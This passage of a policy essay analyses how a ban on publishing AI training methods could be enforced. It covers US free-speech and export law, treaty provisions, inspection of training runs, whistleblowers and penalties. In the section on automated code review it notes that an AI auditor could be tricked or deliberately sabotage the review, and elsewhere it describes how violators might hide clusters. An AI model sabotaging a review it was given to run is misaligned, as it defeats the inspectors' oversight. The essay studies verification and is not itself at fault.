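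The student could avoid an order by not applying for a patent, or by posting her paper first. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) quotes the NSA's director as conceding in 1979 that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if an inventor had published in a journal. She could still apply for a patent after publishing, because American law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to do so. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened this gap by excusing more kinds of disclosure abroad.

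Congress could close the gap by letting agencies issue secrecy orders to anyone, whether or not they had applied for a patent. Officials would then have to find the optimizer before the student posted it, without a patent application to alert them. They might also have to tell researchers which subjects to report, but the patent office's current list of sensitive subjects is secret. The 1971 list, which is public, included inflatable boats, and Nestor doubts that many raft inventors would have expected the military to be interested in their work.

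The secrecy orders have survived for 75 years partly because few people challenge them. In 2007 Secrecy News' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* reported that nobody had ever successfully challenged the constitutionality of orders on private inventors. Nestor writes that such challenges are still rare. An order can end before its target gets a hearing, and the court may then rule the case moot. The orders' survival is therefore weak evidence that a much broader law would survive. A ban on publishing machine learning methods would affect thousands of researchers and several of the world's richest companies, and someone would sue almost immediately.

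### Prior restraint and later punishment

American courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had closed a newspaper, though it said a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. The justices gave different reasons, but later judges have often used Justice Potter Stewart's test, which requires the government to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test.

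Prepublication review is also a prior restraint if an author can't refuse it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. Those rules would be expensive for an office reviewing machine learning papers. In the earlier invented example, reviewers blocked 107 of every 1,000 papers. At that rate, the office would have had to bring about 370 court cases over the 3,460 papers that arXiv listed under machine learning in January 2026.

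A legislature could instead punish people after they publish. That avoids the special rules on prior restraint, but a law that singles out speech because of its subject must still pass strict scrutiny. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

People can also sign away part of their freedom to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The NSA could use similar agreements with AI researchers if it adopted the clearance requirement it was considering. Such agreements are probably the legally safest way to ban publication in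 the United States. They could cover much of the technical staff at the leading companies, but not a pseudonymous Reddit user who had signed nothing.

### Code as speech

Machine learning researchers publish programs as well as papers. American courts have disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects programs, and the three most important cases arose from disputes over encryption and DVD copying.

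In the early 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, and in May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and faced no firm deadline or prompt court review. But the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the decision. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2003. The 1999 decision therefore does not bind any court, though campaigners still cite *Bernstein* as the case that made code speech.

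The second case, *Junger v. Daley*, does bind courts in four midwestern and southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a license to export the same code electronically. An appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They said the government has more room to regulate code because it also makes computers do things, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the revised export rules.

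*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of the three for a government that wants a ban. The New York appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, was speech, but held that Congress had banned it for what it did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. A ban based on what a program does faces an easier test than strict scrutiny. It must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court found that the order against the magazine *2600* met that test.

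### How a ban on methods would fare

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish the student's optimizer, and she posted a paper with an equation and five lines of code. The government would cite *Corley* to argue that the ban was aimed at what the code does to a training run. Her lawyers would answer that DeCSS decrypted a DVD for anyone who ran it, whereas her five lines do nothing dangerous until someone adds data, chips and much more code. The harm would come from readers who understood the idea and used it, and the First Amendment gives its strongest protection to communicating ideas.

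Congress could respond by banning only the code. That would be easier to defend in court but would accomplish little, since any competent programmer could turn the equation back into code in an afternoon. A code ban might be worthwhile for long programs, such as the software that divides a training run among thousands of chips.

A ban on the paper itself would probably have to pass strict scrutiny, and the government has won such a case before. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people who taught foreign terrorist groups peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. Six of the nine justices deferred to officials' judgment that any training could help those groups. Congress could pass a similar law forbidding anyone to teach banned methods to an illegal AI project. But the justices stressed that people could still speak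 freely if they acted independently of the groups, and posting a paper publicly looks more like independent speech than training for a listed organization.

The government's strongest argument would be the one that persuaded Warren, that a court can later lift a mistaken ban on publication but cannot undo a great many deaths. A judge who believed that superintelligence might cause human extinction could find this argument at least as strong as it was for the hydrogen bomb. But it would be hard to connect that danger to one paper. Warren had sworn statements from the secretaries of state and defense and from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, and each described a weapon that already existed. Specialists still disagreed about the benefits of the optimizer Muon after two years of tests, so the government would struggle to prove that an untested optimizer would cause immediate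 and irreparable damage.

A court would probably strike down a law as broad as the website version of MIRI's treaty, because it would cover thousands of harmless papers and be far wider than necessary. A ban limited to a short list of named methods, each with evidence that it makes dangerous training much cheaper, would have a better chance of surviving.

A ban on the experiments would be legally much safer than a ban on describing them. Starting a large training run is an act, and governments regularly license dangerous acts, including laboratory work with deadly viruses. Someone who wants only to keep a method out of mainstream use could support a ban on using it and accept free publication. Supporters of suppression or long delay can't accept free publication, so American free speech law obstructs those two aims most.

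### Export control

The Commerce Department's export regulations cover goods and also "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something on a control list. If a professor in Ohio explains controlled technology to a foreign student, that counts as an export to the student's home country, known as a "deemed export". American AI laboratories employ many foreign citizens, so a license requirement for training methods would affect daily conversation at most of these laboratories.

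Two exclusions take most academic work out of the regulations. One covers published information, including anything on a public website and any manuscript that an author submits to a journal or conference for publication. As in patent law, the government loses its power to restrict a method once it is published. The other exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The student can therefore discuss her unpublished optimizer with a Chinese classmate, as long as she intends to publish it and has not agreed to keep it secret. If she sold the optimizer to a company that kept it secret, the exclusions would no longer apply.

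The United States has used export controls on AI mainly to restrict chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the parameters of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose parameters were already public, and it did not cover training methods as such. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

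Commerce officials could add training methods to the control list and narrow the exclusions without a new act of Congress. Researchers would sue, but one recent case shows they might not win quickly. In 2013 the State Department used arms export rules to make a Texas company, Defense Distributed, take down its files for 3D-printing a plastic gun. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. In 2016 an appeals court left the restriction in place while the lawsuit continued. It reasoned that a temporary loss of free speech was less serious than a permanent risk to national security. The government gave up the case in a 2018 settlement. It had kept the files off the company's website for five years without having to prove the restriction was legal, but copies stayed available elsewhere.

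### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

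That exemption resembles the American one, but the two may treat a new method differently. The American rules stop applying to a manuscript as soon as its author submits it for publication. The Chinese draft exempts what is already public and offers a simplified license for open-source exports, which suggests that Beijing expects some companies to apply before releasing something new. If so, had the draft applied in 2025, Moonshot might have needed permission to publish its corrections to Muon that year, but nobody would have needed permission to repeat them afterwards. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, and must do so until a final list takes effect.

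A license requirement for the first release would give the Chinese government most of what it would need to enforce a publication ban against companies. China's constitution mentions a freedom to do scientific research, but its courts do not strike down laws, so the government would face no equivalent of the *Progressive* case. The government's main reason for restraint is that Chinese companies have won customers and prestige around the world by publishing their models and methods. The draft seems designed to let them continue.

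### Academic freedom in Europe

Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. But another article allows governments to limit Charter rights by law if the limits are necessary and proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. Germany's constitution is stricter because it protects science, research and teaching without listing any exceptions. A German government would have to justify a ban by pointing to another constitutional value, such as the protection of human life.

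Courts would weigh the danger against the restriction, as American judges do in different terms. In 1991, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a British ban that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. The court accepted the ban for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987. It ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression after that, because the information was no longer secret. A European ban on the student's optimizer could lose its legal basis once someone posted the method abroad.

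Europe's export rules, like America's, exempt public information and basic scientific research, but officials and scientists can disagree about what counts as basic research. Ron Fouchier argued that his bird flu paper was basic research and should not have needed a Dutch export license, but a Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, three years after the paper appeared, so the question remains open even though the case concerned only one laboratory and one virus.

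### What a treaty could add

A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use a treaty to override the Constitution. For this reason, when the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declined to accept a clause requiring it to prohibit propaganda for war. The Senate might attach a similar reservation to the word "publishing" in Article VIII if it approved MIRI's agreement. The treaty could still help the government in court, because a judge may find a danger more convincing when China and dozens of other countries have agreed that it exists.

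Matching criminal laws would make it easier to reach people who publish from abroad. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both places. If France banned the student's optimizer and Canada did not, she could post it from Montreal and France would have little hope of extraditing her. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the banned activities and to apply those laws to its own citizens wherever they are. Article VIII, by contrast, leaves members to define their own offenses. If the United States could not punish publication, foreign researchers might be able to publish legally from a large, well-connected country.

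A treaty could also settle which governments must act when people split the work across borders. Without one, each government might decide that the important part of the offense happened elsewhere. Article VIII would require each to act on the part that happened in its own territory, even if it could not prove who had planned the whole offense.

Scher and colleagues propose pressuring countries that refuse to join, with measures such as economic sanctions and visa bans, and offering rewards such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United Nations Security Council could go further, as it did in 2004 when it required every country, including those outside the weapons treaties, to outlaw helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and China could seek a similar resolution on AI, but Britain, France or Russia could veto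 it, and many governments were slow to carry out the 2004 resolution.

Sanctions would work better against a country that trained models than against one that only hosted papers. A large training run needs imported chips, which the members could cut off. A website with a million visitors can run on a few ordinary servers. A government may also keep the site online to antagonize the United States or China, even if it earns nothing from it.

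## Detecting and punishing violations

A government has to detect a violation before it can impose sanctions or bring charges. Article VIII forbids both posting a banned method on a popular website and running a banned experiment on a private computer, but a government would probably notice only the first. The fullest account of how inspectors could look for violations is Scher's June 2026 paper, which catalogs 28 mechanisms. Scher presents it as early work and leaves open which research an agreement should forbid.

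### Who might break the ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project has good security and perhaps its own hidden data center, and inspectors may not know it exists. An established organization, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has a known address and generally obeys the law, but has the skill to do a lot of forbidden work. A rogue academic has fewer resources and may break the law out of conviction. Scher expects rogue academics to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI.

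The student who posts her optimizer is a rogue academic. A covert state project would keep its work secret anyway, so a publication ban would restrain it only by leaving its researchers less to read. To stop the project, other governments would have to enforce the ban on research.

| Group of mechanisms | Number | What inspectors watch | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | People and sites that nobody has declared | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
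| Declared organizations | 12 | Companies and laboratories registered with the authorities | Automated code review, resident auditors, prepublication review |
| Declared chips | 5 | Computers in monitored data centers | Inspection of training runs, checks on what models are doing |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Models, methods and data that would help a violator | Better security at AI companies, limits on releasing models that can do research |

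Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowers, automated code review and inspection of training runs each rank first in their group. Prepublication review is the closest of the 28 mechanisms to an ordinary publication ban. It ranks eighth of the twelve for declared organizations.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project, hidden chips or a false declaration. They are most useful against covert state projects and companies, because these need many people, and least useful against an academic working alone. Scher's model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects from the offender and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a secret government laboratory would not pay a fine, so the members of an agreement would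 have to fund the rewards themselves.

Scher and colleagues left cash rewards out of their draft agreement because other countries might see them as paying citizens to defect. Article X instead cancels any contract that would stop someone from reporting a violation, forbids retaliation, and has member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Two earlier U.S. laws resemble the asylum provision. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

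A researcher whose government reads her messages would also need a safe way to reach the inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a visit does not identify the informant. Rewards could also attract false accusations, so they suggest paying only for reports that investigators can confirm independently. These measures are cheap and need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a whistleblower program could be ready in less than a year.

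Its value depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each of *n* people has a probability *q* of reporting it in a given year, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose each team member independently has a 1% chance, *q*, of reporting a violation within a year. A team of 168, the number of people Moonshot credited with Kimi K2, would have an 82% chance of producing at least one report in that time. A team of 30 would have a 26% chance. If AI agents let 30 people do the work of 168, whistleblowing will become a much less reliable way to detect violations.

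The formula assumes that people decide independently, but a government can frighten all of them at once. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that about 65,000 people worked on the program, yet no senior scientist defected until 1989. Most newcomers thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. Those who were promoted were told at first that the work was defensive, and only later that it was for attack. Many had objections but nobody to tell, and they feared the consequences of quitting.

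The 1989 defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed a program ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that its full scale became clear only with his defection and another in 1992, after nearly two decades of violations. One well-placed insider was eventually enough to expose the program, but a ban on AI research would fail if violations stayed hidden that long. Asylum and safe channels for reporting would probably have shortened the delay, though nobody can say by how much.

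### Interviews and searches

Inspectors could also question people who have not come forward. Both versions of Article IX propose interviews with researchers who used to do restricted work or now work on something close to it. Interviewers would look for contradictions, or for an expert who cannot explain what she has been doing for a year. This method suits former staff of leading companies, because the authorities already know their names. Such interviews have plenty of precedent. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes similar powers for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

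The November 2025 text lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An observer could stop a foreign inspector from bullying her or fishing for trade secrets. But if she works on her government's secret project, she would especially not want its observer in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety.

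Scher also suggests that governments pay for research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Today's polygraphs are also poor at screening large groups. The US National Research Council calculated in 2003 that if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people. Scher acknowledges that polygraphs are unreliable and would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

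Searches provide better evidence, because researchers tend to write down their ideas and keep records of their experiments. Scher proposes warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, which would suit a company or academic under suspicion. For a covert state project, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but no country has ever used the procedure.

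MIRI's Article X provides for a weaker form of inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 inspections a year. But the agreement's Executive Council must first approve each one by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

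Inspections have exposed a program that a government was determined to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found a biological weapons program hidden among Iraq's civilian laboratories and, according to Smithson, forced Iraq to admit it. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept terms that neither the United States nor China would agree to.

### Reading papers before and after publication

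Some violators will publish openly, and inspectors can catch them by reading what they publish. Language models could screen the roughly 40,000 papers that arXiv receives each month, along with blogs and public code. This is the cheapest way to find a rogue academic, and it invades nobody's privacy because the material is public. Inspectors might also notice if a group of specialists suddenly stopped publishing, as Georgy Flerov did with American physicists in 1942. By the time inspectors find a paper, though, other people may have read it. Monitoring the literature therefore helps with delay and exclusion, mainly by making prosecution more likely, but does little for suppression.

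Under Scher's proposal, organizations and researchers whose lawful work is close to restricted research would submit their results to the verification authorities before publication. The authorities would check for restricted research and might use an AI classifier to save time. This review would mostly catch honest mistakes. A company that wants to keep its license would submit its papers, but a student who had decided to break the law would post hers without review, and a secret state laboratory would submit nothing.

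Review would also be more burdensome in machine learning than in nuclear physics, where most weapons work already takes place at secure sites. Programmers often develop methods in public code repositories and may change the code many times a day. If each change counted as a publication, reviewers would constantly be reading unfinished work. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk areas would have to stop working in public. In the United States, the courts might not let the government require such review.

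### Automated code review

An AI system could read all of a declared company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report to the inspectors only facts relevant to the ban, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. A person would look at the material only after such an alert, so the company would not have to show its trade secrets to foreign officials every day.

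Programmers already use similar tools to find mistakes and security flaws. Adapting them for an agreement between rivals is harder, because inspectors must be sure that the system has seen everything it should have. They must also trust its judgment, but a model can miss things, be tricked or, in Scher's more worrying case, deliberately sabotage the review. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI systems that check sensitive data without revealing it are one to four years away.

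The number of false alarms would determine how much privacy the system protected. Suppose 5,000 engineers each make ten changes to their code a week. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of the changes, inspectors would have to read 500 legal ones a week. At 0.1% they would read 50, which a small office could manage. Either rate would require a clear definition of a forbidden method, and earlier attempts to write one for attention or GRPO also covered ordinary statistical methods.

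Human auditors could do the job sooner. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares them to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant, who walk around, question staff and read the daily logs. Baker and colleagues point out that human auditors can design new tests as they go, but they will remember any secrets they see, whereas operators can erase an AI auditor's memory.

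Neither kind of auditor sees what an engineer does at home. Scher's further measures include monitoring software on work computers and, if governments want more assurance, secure offices like those of intelligence agencies, where staff may not bring their own phones or laptops. Many AI researchers would find such offices oppressive, and some would leave for other jobs, though supporters of a halt might not object to their leaving.

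### Inspecting training runs

Inspecting training runs on declared chips is the most important mechanism for keeping a method out of mainstream use. Inspectors only need to check what is about to run on large computers whose locations they already know, so nobody has to find the leak, the leaker or the secret laboratory.

Article IV of the November 2025 agreement describes the procedure for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The developer first submits all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China go to the data center, and each must approve the run in writing. They check the code against the whitelist of methods. The developer may make small changes during training if the inspectors have agreed to them beforehand. Inspectors can rerun parts of the work to confirm that the declared code is what ran. They may also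 ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause.

Suppose the student's optimizer, which needs a third of the usual computation, has leaked to everyone. Without this inspection, a company could use it in a lawful run at the 10²⁴ limit and get roughly the result that once took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. The inspection forces the company to leave the optimizer out, so a run at the limit still achieves only what it did before the leak.

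Someone with a small hidden cluster could still use the optimizer, but would gain much less from it than someone with a large one. A threefold saving in compute is equivalent to 32 extra chips on a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside monitored sites, and to 20,000 extra chips on a cluster of 10,000. Scher and colleagues calculate, using optimistic assumptions about the chips, that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A DeepSeek-V3-sized run would take six years on such a cluster, or two with the optimizer. Two years is slow, but further leaked improvements would shorten it.

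A whitelist also avoids two problems with a list of forbidden methods. Inspectors do not have to predict which new methods will be important, because anything unfamiliar needs approval first. And a whitelist does not point people toward the ideas that governments fear most.

The inspectors would still have to decide how much a method can change before it counts as new. If the whitelist approved GRPO with any settings, it would also allow the higher clipping limit in *DAPO*. If it fixed every setting, developers would need permission for the routine tuning that every training run requires. This would also burden harmless projects such as medical models, although the agreement lets officials make exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles.

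There are fairly good precedents for inspecting training runs. Inspectors already monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. But no inspector has yet had to approve the mathematics of a training run, and checking the training data would be even harder. The data matters because better data can improve a model as much as a better method can, and Scher thinks the techniques for proving which data a model learned from need more research.

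### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

Article IX requires each member state to set penalties that are proportionate to the offense but strong enough to deter it. Scher expects these could include prison. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, and raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. The Sanders bill would allow up to 20 years in prison for developing superintelligence.

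Long sentences may deter less than their supporters hope. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which Scher cites. He found much stronger evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Severity can still have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%.

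A 1% chance of 20 years in prison and a 10% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of about ten weeks. On Nagin's evidence, the second would probably deter more people, and it would do less harm to anyone convicted by mistake. A government with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on inspectors before prisons. But most of this research concerns ordinary crime. AI researchers have well-paid careers to lose, so the threat of dismissal might deter many of them without any threat of prison.

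The chance of getting caught would vary greatly between violators. A large company has hundreds of potential witnesses and could hardly sell a product built on a forbidden method. A student who signed her paper would almost certainly be prosecuted, but she might not be if she posted it anonymously. Scientists on a covert state project would be the least likely to face prosecution, because they would work for the government responsible for prosecuting them.

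Part of Scher's remedy is for national leaders to declare that joining a secret project is a serious offense, even under orders. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and they produced almost 700 pages of reports. But Schlesinger wanted those reports, and a leader who had ordered a secret AI project would not want it reported.

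If a state itself violates the agreement, other states could demand more monitoring, require it to give up chips or impose sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII permits sabotage and military attacks on the hardware of anyone trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The threat might deter a government from starting such a project. But a few researchers using ordinary computers would present no obvious target, and few governments would risk war over evidence that someone had tested a new optimizer.

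### Accidental discoveries

Some people will find a forbidden method by accident. For example, a chemist might speed up her drug-discovery model with a method that also speeds up chatbots. If the law punishes her, other scientists in her position will keep quiet, but if it excuses everyone who claims their discovery was accidental, deliberate violators will claim this too.

Article IX is meant to encourage honesty by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. The national agency would pass the reports to the Research Controls division. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the procedures that American agencies use when classified information ends up on the wrong computer. Those procedures can remove the information from a computer, but the chemist will still know what she found. She might reasonably fear that reporting it would lead to interviews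 and monitoring for years. Governments would probably get more reports if they offered incentives such as confidential credit for the discovery, money or protection from prosecution.

Preregistration would help separate accidents from crimes. Researchers working near the boundary would submit their plans before starting, and an automated system could approve most of them quickly. If a registered project produced a forbidden method, the authorities would have misjudged the plan and could not easily blame the researcher. Someone who had avoided registering would find it harder to plead ignorance. Medical researchers already submit plans for studies on people to ethics boards. But Scher admits that it is difficult to predict what research will lead to. The chemist might also never have thought her work was close enough to AI research to need registering.

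The law could make the penalty for publication depend on intent, as the Atomic Energy Act does. Under that act, someone who reveals nuclear weapons data in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life, while someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way faces at most ten years. A chemist who had no reason to suspect that her method mattered for chatbots would commit neither offense. Prosecutors would have to prove what she knew about the method's effects, which specialists might still dispute.

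### The price of watching researchers

Together, these measures would give governments a great deal of information about a few thousand people, and possibly tens of thousands. The information could include their jobs, finances, work computers and statements to inspectors. The website version of Article IX, from If Anyone Builds It, also allows monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts", a word the November 2025 text leaves out. Scher warns that without safeguards the measures could be used for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could stop legitimate research by mistake.

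Mistaken prosecutions can affect many more people than the defendants. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over their links with China. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers (*Caught in the Crossfire*, 2023). Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the result suggests how a ban might affect foreign researchers at American AI companies, whom both the American government and their own would have reason to watch.

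*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), an independent critique of an earlier MIRI paper on halting AI, calls that plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It argues that mandatory surveillance and central control of computing would invite corruption and abuse, and damage the human freedom the plan aims to protect. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a ban on research, which requires governments to watch people as well as machines.

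Scher and colleagues answer that staying on the current course carries a greater risk of tyranny. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. The safeguards they propose are narrow legal powers, openness about how governments use those powers, and oversight by several countries. Scher adds that automated review could keep people from seeing most private material.

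The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only readers who think that someone is likely to build it soon and that a ban could prevent it. Whether or not readers accept the comparison, the safeguards work better for chips than for people. Narrow powers are practical when inspectors visit a few large data centers. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. A ban on research can't keep to that limit, because researchers can develop many methods with only a few chips.

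Even oversight by several countries would do little to stop a government from using the ban as an excuse to arrest its own researchers. The United States and China would each watch for signs that the other was enforcing the ban too weakly, but neither would have much reason to protect the other's researchers from such arrests. Researchers may ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies, but Article IX gives them no appeal against a penalty. An independent court to hear such appeals, and rules requiring inspectors to delete information they did not need, would partly answer the objection.

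Some mechanisms could also do more harm than others. Tracking where researchers go requires a lot of surveillance of individuals and would probably miss the most careful violators. Whistleblower channels and inspections of training runs require little such surveillance. A government that wanted only exclusion could adopt these two and leave out most of the rest.

### Secret data centers

Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on AI research. In his 2025 talk, he called verification one of the weak points of MIRI's plan and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". The 2026 catalog is better organized, but several of its mechanisms, especially those for checking what chips are doing, still need a lot of research.

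He considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A violator could use one to test methods and to run AI models that generate the methods and code. On declared chips, inspectors could look for signs of this with classifiers like those AI companies already use to detect forbidden requests. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the check would give real confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly all chips.

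Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In the talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside before inspectors counted them, and assign a few of their best scientists to use those chips. Longer negotiations would give both countries more time to do this.

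## How much delay an imperfect ban could buy

Inspectors would probably miss some clusters of a few dozen chips, so a few people could keep developing machine learning methods in secret. The ban might still be worth having if it slowed them down enough. If a hidden group took 30 years to do what it could otherwise have done in seven, governments would have gained 23 years, even though the group eventually succeeded. To estimate the delay, one first needs to know how fast methods improve without restrictions, and researchers' estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

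### How fast the required computation falls

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI's proposal relies on comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They added that better methods had still mattered less over the decade than growth in computation.

Ho has since become less confident in the threefold figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which he wrote in February 2026, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

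Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single capability score and compared it with training computation. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold depending on which family of Llama models was used to measure the effect of computation alone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that had reached each score with the least computation so far. The median trend was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher, who did the analysis, expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

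Comparisons of this kind can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve 244 million-fold in a year.

Part of the recent progress may not come from methods in the usual sense. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but its design isn't different enough to explain that much improvement. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the computation to train, not counting the computation used to train BERT.

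Good training data is harder to leak than an equation, which would help a ban, but a hidden group could make its own data from the outputs of any strong model still in public use. That data would help the group catch up with existing models much more than overtake them. A 60-fold rate of catching up therefore probably overstates how fast the group could reach a capability that nobody has built yet.

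### What a group with few chips can discover

A hidden group would also have to test its ideas. Barnett estimated how much computation this took for the 36 methods in his 2025 catalogue by adding up the experiments in the original papers. A quarter of the methods needed almost none. Many of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, ran on hardware with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

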